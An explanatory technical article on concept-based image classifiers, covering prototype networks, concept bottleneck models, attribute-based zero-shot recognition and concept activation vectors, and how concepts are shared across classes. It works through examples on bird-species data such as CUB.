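# Concept-based image classifiers and the sharing of concepts across classes

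## What a concept vector is and what it can be shared between

Concept-based image classifiers assign pictures to classes, such as bird species, using parts and properties that people can name. An ordinary neural network computes the species from a photograph through long lists of unnamed numbers. A concept-based classifier first computes how strongly the photograph shows a yellow belly or a hooked beak, then derives the species from those values. A user can compare the values with the photograph and, in many designs, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

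A concept here is a part or property of the pictured object that a person can name, such as "red wing". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts more broadly, as abstract entities that humans understand, that several data samples share, and that are directly relevant to the task. This definition requires a concept to recur across images but leaves open whether it must also recur across classes, and the models differ on this point.

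Most of the work uses one of two families of model. Prototype networks learn from class labels alone and show the user each concept, called a prototype, without a name, as a patch of a training photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) brought these networks to bird recognition with a model called ProtoPNet. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people supply named concepts and label the training images with them. The model first predicts these concepts, then predicts the class from their scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) made this design standard.

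### From an image to a class

The process begins with a backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an image into features. Chen and colleagues resize each bird photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, and their backbone returns a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly one region of the picture. *Bi-ICE* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer grid of 14 × 14. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image areas that feed neighbouring cells are large and overlap, so a cell's numbers can depend on pixels well outside the region a user sees highlighted.

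A concept vector is a list of numbers of the same length as a feature vector, which makes the two comparable. Three measures are common:

- The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count.
- Euclidean distance measures how far apart the vectors lie, and a model then has to convert small distances into high scores. ProtoPNet uses log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε a small constant.

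Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond L₂* that doubling a feature vector doubles its dot product with a concept vector but leaves the cosine unchanged, because the direction is the same. They also cite work on ProtoPNeXt, a later prototype network, which found that switching from Euclidean to cosine similarity was the main source of recent gains in accuracy.

The comparison yields one number per cell, but the model needs a single concept score per image. Most prototype networks take the maximum over all cells, so a small beak counts in full wherever it appears. *Net2Vec* (2018) averages the features over all positions before comparing them, which dilutes the contribution of a small part. ProtoPool, the model in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021), subtracts the average similarity from the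 maximum, so a concept scores high only if it matches a narrow area.

Finally, a linear layer turns concept scores into class scores. It has one weight for every pair of concept and class. For each class, it multiplies each concept score by the weight for that pair and adds up the products. The classifier predicts the class with the highest total.

This invented example shows the arithmetic using four real species. The photograph shows a tropical kingbird on a branch. The backbone returns four cells with three numbers each, and the similarity is the dot product. The column headings give the concept vectors.

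| Cell | Feature vector | Yellow belly (1, 0, 0) | Hooked beak (0, 0.6, 0.8) | Black crown (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.10 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Crown | (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Belly | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Branch | (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Concept score (maximum)** | | **0.90** | **0.86** | **0.18** |

For the beak cell and "hooked beak", the calculation is 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The linear layer's weight is 1 if a species has the concept and −0.5 if it does not. ProtoPNet starts with the same values, using 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes.

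| Species | Yellow belly | Hooked beak | Black crown | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.67 |
| Wilson's warbler | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Prothonotary warbler | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Loggerhead shrike | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.32 |

The kingbird scores highest because it is the only class that gains points from both the yellow belly and the hooked beak. The softmax function, which exponentiates the class scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, gives it a probability of 0.53, against 0.19 for Wilson's warbler. Correcting a concept score by hand is called an intervention. For example, if a birder decides that the beak is straight and sets the hooked-beak score to 0, the kingbird's class score falls to 0.81, below the 1.08 for Wilson's warbler.

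With cosine similarity, the branch cell's match with "black crown" in the same picture would rise from 0.16 to 0.72, because the cell's feature vector is very short and cosine similarity divides by its length. The kingbird still scores higher, 1.61 to 1.19, but a piece of bark now counts as good evidence of a black crown. A real model would not necessarily make such a large error, because training would adapt the vectors to the similarity measure.

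The arithmetic in a CBM is much the same. A concept vector is the row of weights that the model applies to the backbone's features to compute one concept's score, and a logistic function turns that score into a probability. Papers on these models often use "concept vector" to mean the list of all concept scores for one image instead.

### The CUB dataset and the usual measurements

Most comparisons between these models rely on one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Paid workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk drew a box around the bird in every image, clicked on the positions of 15 parts, such as beak and belly, and noted which parts were visible. The recorded position of a part is the median of five workers' clicks.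 The workers also answered questions on 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, with 15 attributes for belly colour alone. Wah and colleagues based the attributes on an online tool for identifying birds.

The dataset suits the study of sharing, as its makers intended. All 200 species have the same basic set of parts, and Wah and colleagues call attribute-based recognition "another form of model sharing". The attribute labels are noisy, however. According to Koh and colleagues, each label came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore kept 112 attributes and used majority vote to give all images of a species the same labels.

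Accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) uses a typical split of CUB, with 4,796 images for training, 1,198 for validation and 5,794 for testing. Each species has fewer than 30 training and validation images combined. Random guessing would score about 0.5%. Wah and colleagues reached 10.3% on uncropped photographs with the methods of their day. Hong and colleagues report 79.4% for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional backbone, and 87.7% for a larger vision transformer, both without concepts. All such figures need caution because Caltech warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the collection used to train many backbones. A backbone may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs.

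Concept accuracy, the share of correct concept labels, can be high even for a model that has learned nothing about the concepts. In the CUB labels that Koh and colleagues use, "absent" outnumbers "present" about nine to one, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong on only about 10% of labels. The same problem affects linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers that researchers train on frozen features to find out what those features contain. Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary bird classifier for the 112 concepts and found an error of 9.3%, against 3.4% for a CBM trained on the same concepts. The probe's error is only slightly lower than that of always answering "absent". However, its F1 score, which combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of present concepts found, was 0.77, against 0.92 for the CBM, so the ordinary network held a good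 deal of information about the concepts. A successful probe shows only that someone can read a concept from the features, and Koh and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the network uses that concept to reach its answer.

### Sharing across classes, images and concepts

Papers describe concepts as "shared" in three senses that are independent of one another.

Sharing across classes means that more than one class can use the same vector. In the example, the kingbird and the shrike shared one "hooked beak" vector. ProtoPNet would give each class its own vectors.

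A concept vector is shared across images if it stays the same from one image to the next. A trained ProtoPNet compares every new image with the same fixed vectors. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that computes new vectors for each image. For every concept, the model generates two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", estimates a probability p that the concept is present, and passes the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ to the linear layer. If p is 0.1 but a user knows the concept is present, the user can set p to 1, and the layer then receives only c⁺. In Hong and colleagues' model, every image starts from the same learned vectors, and an attention mechanism then adjusts them to that image's features. A vector that changes with the image can also change with the species, so the kingbird and the shrike may share the concept name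 "hooked beak" while the linear layer receives quite different numbers for each.

Concepts can share the features from which a model computes their scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues derive all concept vectors from a single embedding, one list of numbers for the whole image. In ProtoPNet, all prototypes use the same grid, but each prototype's score depends only on the cell that matches it best. A common embedding is efficient, but it means the score for "hooked beak" can depend on anything in the embedding, including the colour of the belly.

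| Model | Across classes | Across images | Source of concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues) | Not shared | Fixed vectors | Best cell of a common grid |
| ProtoPool (Rymarczyk and colleagues) | Partly shared | Fixed vectors | Common grid, best cell against the average |
| CBM (Koh and colleagues) | Fully shared | Fixed weights | Common features of the whole image |
| Concept embedding model (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | Fully shared | Recomputed for each image | One common embedding |
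| Bi-ICE (Hong and colleagues) | Fully shared | Common start, adjusted to each image | All cells of a common grid |

### Class-owned, fully shared and partly shared concepts

A class-owned concept is one that only a single class may use. The four species would then need six vectors instead of the example's three: a yellow belly each for the kingbird and the two warblers, a hooked beak each for the kingbird and the shrike, and a black crown for Wilson's warbler. Le and colleagues find that most prototype models for classification and segmentation work this way. Class-owned vectors are expected to fit each class more closely, since the kingbird's vector can capture the particular yellow of a kingbird. However, they duplicate concepts that classes have in common. *ProtoPShare* (2020) attributes the large number of prototypes in ProtoPNet to this rule. At ten per species, CUB needs 2,000. Each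 vector also gets its positive examples from only one species, and nothing in the model records that three of the birds have yellow bellies.

ProtoPNet's training also penalises any prototype that closely matches images of another class. Chen and colleagues say this steers prototypes toward what is characteristic of their own class. A kingbird prototype that matched any yellow belly would be penalised whenever a warbler with a yellow belly appeared. Training therefore favours something closer to "yellow belly as kingbirds have it", which is harder to name.

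A fully shared concept belongs to one pool that every class can use. Three vectors are then enough, and the one for "yellow belly" is trained on images of three species at once and could be reused for a fifth species with a yellow belly. Variety in the training images should also help separate a concept from its surroundings. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting CUB birds onto new backgrounds, with one type of scene for each species, and then reassigning the scenes at test time. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and a CBM misclassified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to each concept appearing in several species and so against several backgrounds. The ordinary network has no concepts at all, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing them.

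Full sharing loses detail because one "hooked beak" vector has to cover both the shrike's heavy hook and the kingbird's slight one. Species with identical concept lists also become hard to tell apart. Without "black crown", the two warblers in the example would have the same weights and so always the same class score. A designer can add concepts until all species differ, or let the concept scores carry information beyond what the concept names describe, which is called leakage.

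A partly shared concept is available to some classes but not all. For the same two warblers, Rymarczyk and colleagues' model used four common prototypes for yellow feathers and gave each species three of its own for head and wings. ProtoPool draws on 202 prototypes for all of CUB and allows each species at most ten. This keeps much of the reduction in prototypes that a common pool allows, while leaving room for the details that separate similar species. Le and colleagues' survey divides prototypes only into class-specific and shared, and it classes ProtoPool's as shared, so it doesn't distinguish them from prototypes available to every class.

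Partial sharing also requires deciding which classes may use each concept, and that decision can itself carry information. If only the two warblers may use a certain "yellow belly" vector, and the kingbird has another, a high score on the warblers' vector is evidence of a warbler as well as a yellow belly.

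## Shared features, attributes and concept directions, 2004 to 2018

Researchers were already asking which classes should use which features before concept-based models existed. In the early 2000s, a program that searched photographs for several kinds of object usually ran a separate detector for each kind, each with its own features. In *Sharing features for multiclass object detection*, Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2004) doubted that this approach would scale to hundreds or thousands of objects. Their training procedure, JointBoost, chooses a group of classes to share each feature. Their 2007 journal paper, *Sharing visual features for multiclass and multiview object detection*, gives the fullest account of the procedure and reports tests on 21 kinds of object, including computer screens and stop signs.

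### Detectors that share features

A feature in this system measures how well a small patch, cut at random from a training image, matches the picture at a certain position relative to the object's centre. The patches are between 4 × 4 and 14 × 14 pixels, and there are 2,000 to choose from. JointBoost selects among them by boosting, a method that adds up many weak rules to make one strong classifier. Each weak rule is a "stump", which compares a single feature with a threshold θ and returns one value, a, if the feature exceeds it and another, b, if it does not. The procedure runs as follows:

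1. Give every training example a weight of 1 for each class.
2. Take a candidate group of classes. Find the feature, the threshold and the values a and b that give the smallest weighted squared error over all classes. Classes in the group receive the stump's output, and each class outside it receives a constant of its own.
3. Repeat step 2 for other groups and keep the group with the lowest error.
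4. Add the resulting outputs to the running score of each class.
5. Multiply each weight by e^(−zh), where h is the output just added and z is +1 if the example belongs to the class and −1 if it does not. Examples on which the new rule was wrong now count for more. Return to step 2.

The constants in step 2 ensure that a class joins a group only if the feature itself helps. Background examples far outnumber examples of any one object, so a class could otherwise seem to benefit from a stump that merely lowered its score everywhere, which the constant already does.

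With 21 classes there are 2,097,151 possible groups, too many to try in every round. Torralba and colleagues therefore start with the single class that gains most, keep adding the class that helps most, and pick the best of the 21 groups this produces. The groups can overlap, which a tree of classes would not allow. Overlap is useful for the characters R, b and 3, where R and b share the vertical line on the left, R and 3 share the curve at the top right, and b and 3 share the curve at the bottom right.

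Torralba and colleagues measured how much sharing reduced the number of features needed to reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On artificial data with nine classes, separate classifiers needed 63 stumps, while classifiers that shared features needed 17. With up to 29 real object classes, the number of features grew in proportion to the number of classes when each class had its own features, and roughly logarithmically when classes shared them. Under logarithmic growth, going from 10 to 20 classes adds no more features than going from 5 to 10. The reduction depended on choosing the groups well. On the artificial data, sharing within random groups or the best pairs of classes took fewer features than separate training, but the number still grew linearly.

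Sharing also reduced the number of training images needed. In a test with 12 kinds of object, each feature was used for 5.4 classes on average, and separate detectors needed about 2.1 times as many examples to perform equally well. When the 12 "classes" were views of a car from different angles, which look more alike, each feature was used for seven classes, and separate detectors needed 4.8 times as many examples. But Torralba and colleagues found that with plenty of examples and features, shared and separate detectors performed equally well.

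A shared feature is less informative about any one class, so each class needs more of them. When Torralba and colleagues trained a detector on a traffic sign alone, it picked out pieces of the sign, but when they trained it jointly with 20 other classes, it used generic arrangements of edges. They also warn that the more features two classes share, the more likely the system is to confuse them. The shared features were also not concepts that a person could name, since those learned for faces did not correspond neatly to eyes, noses or mouths.

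### Recognising a class from its description

Two papers at the same conference in 2009 used attributes, or nameable properties, as the features that classes share. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, collected labels for 64 attributes, such as "furry" and "has wheel", on photographs of 20 everyday kinds of object from the standard Pascal collection. They added 12 new classes from Yahoo image search, including zebras, centaurs and mugs. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, assembled Animals with Attributes, which became a standard test. According to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the dataset has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attribute values for each kind.

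Both groups set out to recognise classes for which they had no training images, a task now known as zero-shot recognition. An attribute classifier for "furry" can learn from dogs and sheep and then be applied to an animal it has never met. Lampert and colleagues' method, direct attribute prediction, has two stages, which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) describes in a later evaluation of the field. The first stage estimates the probability of each attribute in the image. The second compares these probabilities with each new class's list:

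score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here x is the image and aₘᶜ is the entry (present or absent) for attribute m in the list for class c. The numerator is the probability of that entry given the image, and the denominator is how common it is in general. The method chooses the class with the highest score.

Suppose the new classes are leopard, pig and humpback whale, and the attributes are spots, hooves and living in water. For a photograph, the classifiers give these attributes probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If every entry is equally common, the denominators are the same for all classes and can be left out.

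| Class | Spots | Hooves | Lives in water | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | present: 0.8 | absent: 0.7 | absent: 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Pig | absent: 0.2 | present: 0.3 | absent: 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Humpback whale | absent: 0.2 | absent: 0.7 | present: 0.1 | 0.014 |

The photograph is therefore classified as a leopard, although no leopard pictures were used in training. The calculation treats the attributes as independent evidence, so a visual cue that two classifiers respond to is counted twice.

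Farhadi and colleagues used a simpler rule and chose the class whose attribute list was closest to the predicted attributes. On the 12 new classes they reached 32.5% accuracy from descriptions alone, against about 8% for guessing. A classifier trained directly on image features needed roughly eight photographs per class to match this. In a 2014 test on Animals with Attributes, direct attribute prediction with ordinary, separately trained attribute classifiers correctly identified 26.3% of images from ten unseen classes, against 10% for guessing.

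Predicted attributes helped only slightly on familiar classes. Farhadi and colleagues reached 59.4% on Pascal with them and 58.5% with image features alone. Even a classifier given the correct labels for their 64 attributes told the Pascal classes apart only 74% of the time. To separate the classes better, they added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each a learned distinction between randomly chosen sets of classes or attributes. These helped with classification, but nobody could use them in a written description.

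In Animals with Attributes, all photographs of a class share the same attribute labels. If the list for an animal includes hooves, a photograph of it counts as an example of hooves even when tall grass hides them. Lampert and colleagues also allow geographic information as an attribute, which a classifier can only infer from the animal's appearance or surroundings. A classifier can therefore do well on the dataset either by detecting an attribute or by recognising the animal and predicting the attributes that usually go with it.

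### Attributes that occur together

Farhadi and colleagues noticed a related problem with wheels. In photographs of cars, buses, motorbikes and trains, metal surrounds nearly every wheel, so a "wheel" classifier may learn to detect metal instead and then fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between the "wheel" and "metallic" labels was 0.71 on Pascal and 0.17 on the Yahoo images, but when classifiers trained on Pascal labelled the Yahoo images, their predictions for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.56.

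To address this, they selected features within one class at a time. They first found the image features that best separate cars with visible wheels from cars without them, then did the same for buses and the other classes, and trained a single wheel classifier on the selected features. Both kinds of car are metallic, so metal does little to distinguish them. The correlation between predictions fell to 0.28, and accuracy from descriptions alone rose from 25.2% to the 32.5% given above.

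This needs attribute labels for individual images, and it fails if two attributes also occur together within each class. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, sought a remedy without either limitation. The title refers to sharing image features between attributes, not between classes. If "brown" and "furry" always occur together in training and their classifiers use the same image features, the training data provides no way to distinguish the two.

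Their method trains all attribute classifiers at once and charges a penalty for the features they use. Let w be the weight that an attribute's classifier gives to an image feature. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three penalties:

- **All attributes compete.** The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all weights. A classifier pays the full price for a feature even if another classifier already uses it.
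- **All attributes share.** For each feature, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared weights over all attributes. This makes it cheaper for a classifier to reuse a feature that others already use.
- **Attributes share within groups.** The square root covers only attributes of the same kind, such as colours or beak shapes, and the results for the groups are added.

If the classifiers for "brown" and "furry" assign weights of 3 and 4 to the same feature, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 when all attributes are in one group and 3 + 4 = 7 when colour and texture are separate groups. Separating the groups therefore removes the lower penalty for sharing a feature between "brown" and "furry" but keeps it for "brown" and "red".

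Jayaraman and colleagues used CUB's attribute groups and nine ready-made groups for Animals with Attributes. They made three groups themselves for a set of 25 attributes from Farhadi and colleagues' data. They fed the attribute probabilities into Lampert and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of images from unseen classes that each version identified.

| Training of attribute classifiers | CUB, 100 unseen species | Animals with Attributes, 10 unseen classes | Pascal and Yahoo, 12 unseen classes |
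|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| All attributes share | 7.3 | 19.4 | 7.0 |
| All attributes compete | 7.3 | 25.3 | 9.9 |
| Each attribute trained separately | 9.7 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Sharing within groups | 10.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |

Sharing among all attributes gave the worst result, or tied for worst, on every dataset. But making all attributes compete also did worse than training them separately, so sharing alone does not explain the losses. Outside knowledge of which attributes are alike helped on the two larger datasets. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that the third dataset's 25 attributes were too few for reliable zero-shot recognition.

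A second experiment tested whether the classifiers had learned the attributes themselves. Jayaraman and colleagues picked out images from familiar classes in which an attribute differs from the usual label for the class, such as a cat whose ears are hidden. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which measures how consistently images with an attribute rank above images without it and has a maximum of 1. On all the Pascal images, separate training scored 0.38 and sharing within groups scored 0.30. On the selected images, sharing did better, with 0.33 to 0.28 for separate training. An ordinary test on familiar classes can therefore favour a classifier that relies on correlations, as long as those correlations hold. Recent tests on recombined attributes apply the same idea to modern networks.

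### Attributes that look different on different classes

A classifier can also fail when a concept has one name but several appearances. Chen and Grauman (2014), in *Inferring Analogous Attributes*, point out that fluffiness on a dog does not look like fluffiness on a towel. A classifier trained on pooled images of both learns only what they have in common. Chen, Jayaraman, Sha and colleagues, in the later *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, trace both this problem and the confusion of correlated attributes largely to indiscriminate "oversharing".

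Chen and Grauman trained a separate classifier for each combination of class and attribute, such as "furry dog". When they trained each one only on images of its own class, the classifiers did worse than one universal classifier for the attribute, because many combinations had too few images. They then trained each one on images of all classes but weighted mistakes on its own class ten times as heavily. This let the "furry dog" classifier learn from furry cats where they resembled furry dogs.

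Even this requires some labelled images of the class with and without the attribute. In the part of the ImageNet collection that Chen and Grauman used, with 384 classes and 25 attributes, only 16% of the possible pairs had them. They inferred the missing classifiers by tensor factorisation. The existing classifiers form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, indexed by class n, attribute m and position d in the classifier's list of weights. The method approximates every entry with three shorter lists of numbers:

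w(n, m, d) ≈ Σₖ O(k, n) · A(k, m) · C(k, d), with k running from 1 to 30

The method represents each class, each attribute and each weight position with 30 numbers, which it fits to the existing classifiers. It can then build a "striped dog" classifier without any labelled images of striped dogs. It learns the numbers for "dog" from classifiers such as "spotted dog" and "brown dog", and those for "striped" from classifiers for other striped animals. Combining these with the numbers for the weight positions gives all the weights of the new classifier.

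To test the result, Chen and Grauman removed one classifier at a time, inferred it from the rest and compared the inferred classifier with the original on held-out images. On ImageNet, mean average precision was 0.714 for universal classifiers, 0.730 for class-specific ones trained on images and 0.726 for inferred ones. Borrowing the classifier of the most similar class gave 0.619. The order was the same on a collection of 280 scene types, with 0.634 for universal, 0.651 for class-specific and 0.643 for inferred classifiers.

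These average gains are small, but the effect varied by attribute. The inferred classifiers helped most when an attribute looked unusual on a class, as spots do on a killer whale, and could make results worse for attributes such as "black" that look much the same everywhere. The experiment favours an intermediate arrangement, in which classes share an attribute to the extent that it looks similar on them. It gives little support to fully class-owned concepts, since the best classifiers still learned from other classes and complete separation did worst.

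Another practical difficulty with class-specific attributes is that someone must know a picture shows a dog before choosing the "fluffy dog" classifier. Chen and Grauman addressed this by averaging over the predicted class probabilities, which lowered the ImageNet figure for inferred classifiers only slightly, to 0.722. But the attribute score then depends on a guess about the class, and an animal that belongs to none of the known classes has no classifier of its own.

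### Looking for concepts inside trained networks

All these systems used image features that people had designed. Deep networks learn their own features, so researchers asked whether some of these features match concepts that people can name, even though the networks were not trained to recognize those concepts. Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, examines a trained network one channel at a time. A channel is the set of values at one position in the feature vector across all cells of the grid, so it forms a coarse map of where in the image those values are high.

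The method uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each channel it sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of values exceed, enlarges the map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. It then compares this area with the outlined concept over the whole dataset:

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

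If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, "wheel" covers 800 and the two overlap in 300, their intersection over union is 300/1,500 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, so a channel labelled "wheel" may also respond to many other things.

In Net2Vec (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi learned a weight for every channel and used the weighted sum to find or outline a concept. For most concepts this worked better than using the best single channel, and one channel often contributed to several concepts. The weights form a concept vector, so a concept was now represented by a direction in feature space that need not line up with any one channel.

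Also in 2018, Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which need no outlines. A user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their features at one layer of the network. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped images.

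So far this is only a linear probe. To find out whether the network uses the concept, Kim and colleagues measure how the score of a class changes when the features move slightly in the direction of the concept. If f(x) is the list of features of image x, and hₖ computes the score of class k from them, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the class score rises with each feature. With a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8, 0), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4, so moving toward "striped" raises the score. The method, called TCAV, repeats this for many images of the class and reports the share with a positive result:

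TCAV score = number of images of class k with S(x) > 0 / number of images of class k

If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on how large S(x) is, so a very slight positive sensitivity in every photograph would give a score of 1. Because the random images influence the vector, Kim and colleagues train it many times with different random sets and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

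The class affects hₖ but not the concept vector v, so a user can test one "striped" vector against zebras, tigers and every other class the network can predict. This makes "striped" a fully shared concept by construction. The network was trained without this vector, and its class decision does not have to depend on it. Later researchers collected such vectors into concept banks and built classifiers on top of them.

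A concept activation vector's reliability depends partly on the random images used to train it. Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau showed in 2025 that the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so using four times as many images halves the typical deviation between training runs. However, more images do not fix every problem. Angus Nicolson, Lisa Schut and colleagues found in 2024 that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the picture, and that vectors for different concepts can become entangled. If most of the striped examples show animals on grass and the random images do not, a larger random set gives a more stable vector that still mixes stripes with grass.

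## Prototype networks and the move to shared parts, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet, which bases every class score on concept vectors called prototypes. These are built into the network, whereas a user adds concept activation vectors to a finished one. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, so it needs 2,000 for CUB and 1,960 for the 196 car models of Stanford Cars, the other usual test for these networks. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tried to reduce these numbers by letting classes share prototypes.

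### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

ProtoPNet's concept score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), rises steeply as the distance d between a prototype and the closest cell shrinks. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, 2.40 at 0.1 and 9.21 for an exact match, so one near-perfect match can outweigh several loose ones.

Training has three stages, which can repeat:

1. Hold the last layer's weights at their starting values of 1 and −0.5. Adjust the backbone and the prototypes together to reduce the loss described below.
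2. Replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of its own class. This step is called projection.
3. Hold the backbone and prototypes fixed and adjust the last layer. A penalty on the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes pushes most of them from −0.5 to about 0.

The loss in the first stage is the classification error plus two further costs, each with its own weight. For n training images, where z is the feature vector of a cell and p is a prototype, the costs are:

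cluster cost = (1/n) Σ min ‖z − p‖², over all cells and the prototypes of the image's own class

separation cost = −(1/n) Σ min ‖z − p‖², over all cells and the prototypes of all other classes

Suppose the closest of the ten kingbird prototypes is at a squared distance of 0.2 from a kingbird photograph, and the closest of the other 1,990 prototypes is at 0.9. The photograph then adds 0.2 to the first sum and −0.9 to the second. Training lowers both sums by bringing the kingbird prototype closer and pushing the other one away.

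Projection ensures that the user sees the evidence the model uses. Before this step, a prototype may lie between several patches and correspond to none of them. Moving it can change predictions, and Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a simplified last layer with weights of 1 and 0. If every prototype moves only a short way, compared with its distance from the image's features, no class score changes in the harmful direction by more than

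m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a prototype may move. The product inside the logarithm always lies between 2 and 2.25, so the limit for ten prototypes is between 6.9 and 8.1 points. A prediction is safe if the winning class leads by at least twice that amount.

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird. With ResNet-34, a fairly small convolutional backbone, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy and the plain network 82.3%. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the plain network's to 2.9 points above it. On uncropped photographs, the three ProtoPNets they tried scored between 72.7% and 75.7%.

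### Why two identical eyes end up far apart

The separation cost discourages prototypes for parts that species have in common, and can even separate parts that look identical. *ProtoPShare* gives the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which each have their own eye prototype in ProtoPNet.

Suppose the two birds' eyes look the same and the backbone gives them the same feature vector. A Henslow prototype at that vector brings the cluster cost of Henslow photographs to 0. But it is also at distance 0 from every Lincoln photograph. The separation cost of those photographs is then 0, the worst possible value, since all others are negative. In a Lincoln photograph, the last layer also uses the strong match to raise the score for Henslow's sparrow and lower the score for Lincoln's sparrow.

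Moving the prototype away from the Lincoln eyes does not help, because it moves away from the Henslow eyes too. Training can either replace the eye with a part that differs between the species or change the backbone until the two eyes produce different features. Changing the backbone requires some difference between the photographs, but not necessarily in the eye. A cell's features also depend on the surrounding pixels, so a difference in the crown pattern or the usual background may be enough. The changed backbone then gives two prototypes that a person would call the same eye but that lie far apart in feature space.

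ProtoPNet's optional pruning step has a similar bias. It removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, because Chen and colleagues found that these usually show background. But this also removes prototypes of body parts that several species share. The ProtoPShare team examined the removed prototypes and judged that about 30% showed significant parts of the bird or car.

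### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare starts from a finished ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes. Distance between vectors is a poor guide to which ones belong together, since training has pushed similar parts apart. The method compares what the prototypes respond to instead. Let g(x, p) be the score of prototype p on training image x. The similarity of two prototypes is

1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, p̃))²

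with the sum running over the whole training set. In an invented example with four images, one eye prototype scores 5.1, 4.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another scores 4.9, 5.0, 0.5 and 0.7. The squared differences add up to 0.13, so the similarity is 7.7. A belly prototype with scores of 5.0, 0.7, 4.6 and 0.4 has a similarity of only 0.03 to the first eye.

In each round, the method takes a set percentage of the most similar prototype pairs, deletes one prototype from each pair and adds its class weights to those of the other. If one eye prototype has a weight of 1 for Henslow's sparrow and 0 for Lincoln's, and the other has the reverse, the remaining prototype has a weight of 1 for both. The method then briefly retrains the last layer. Retraining the prototypes or the backbone as well gave much lower accuracy, at most 65.9% with ResNet-34, compared with 74.7% when only the last layer was retrained.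 Accuracy fell less when each round merged a smaller percentage of pairs. In one case, the method merged 18 prototypes from 17 bird species into one for a belly brighter than the wings.

A theorem extends Chen and colleagues' limit from projection to merging. If every deleted prototype was very close to its replacement, merging cannot overturn a prediction made by a wide enough margin. Each merged prototype can lower the correct class's score, or raise a rival's, by at most 0.69 to 0.81 points, depending on δ. If both classes have eight of their ten prototypes merged, a lead of about 11 to 13 points is enough to preserve the prediction.

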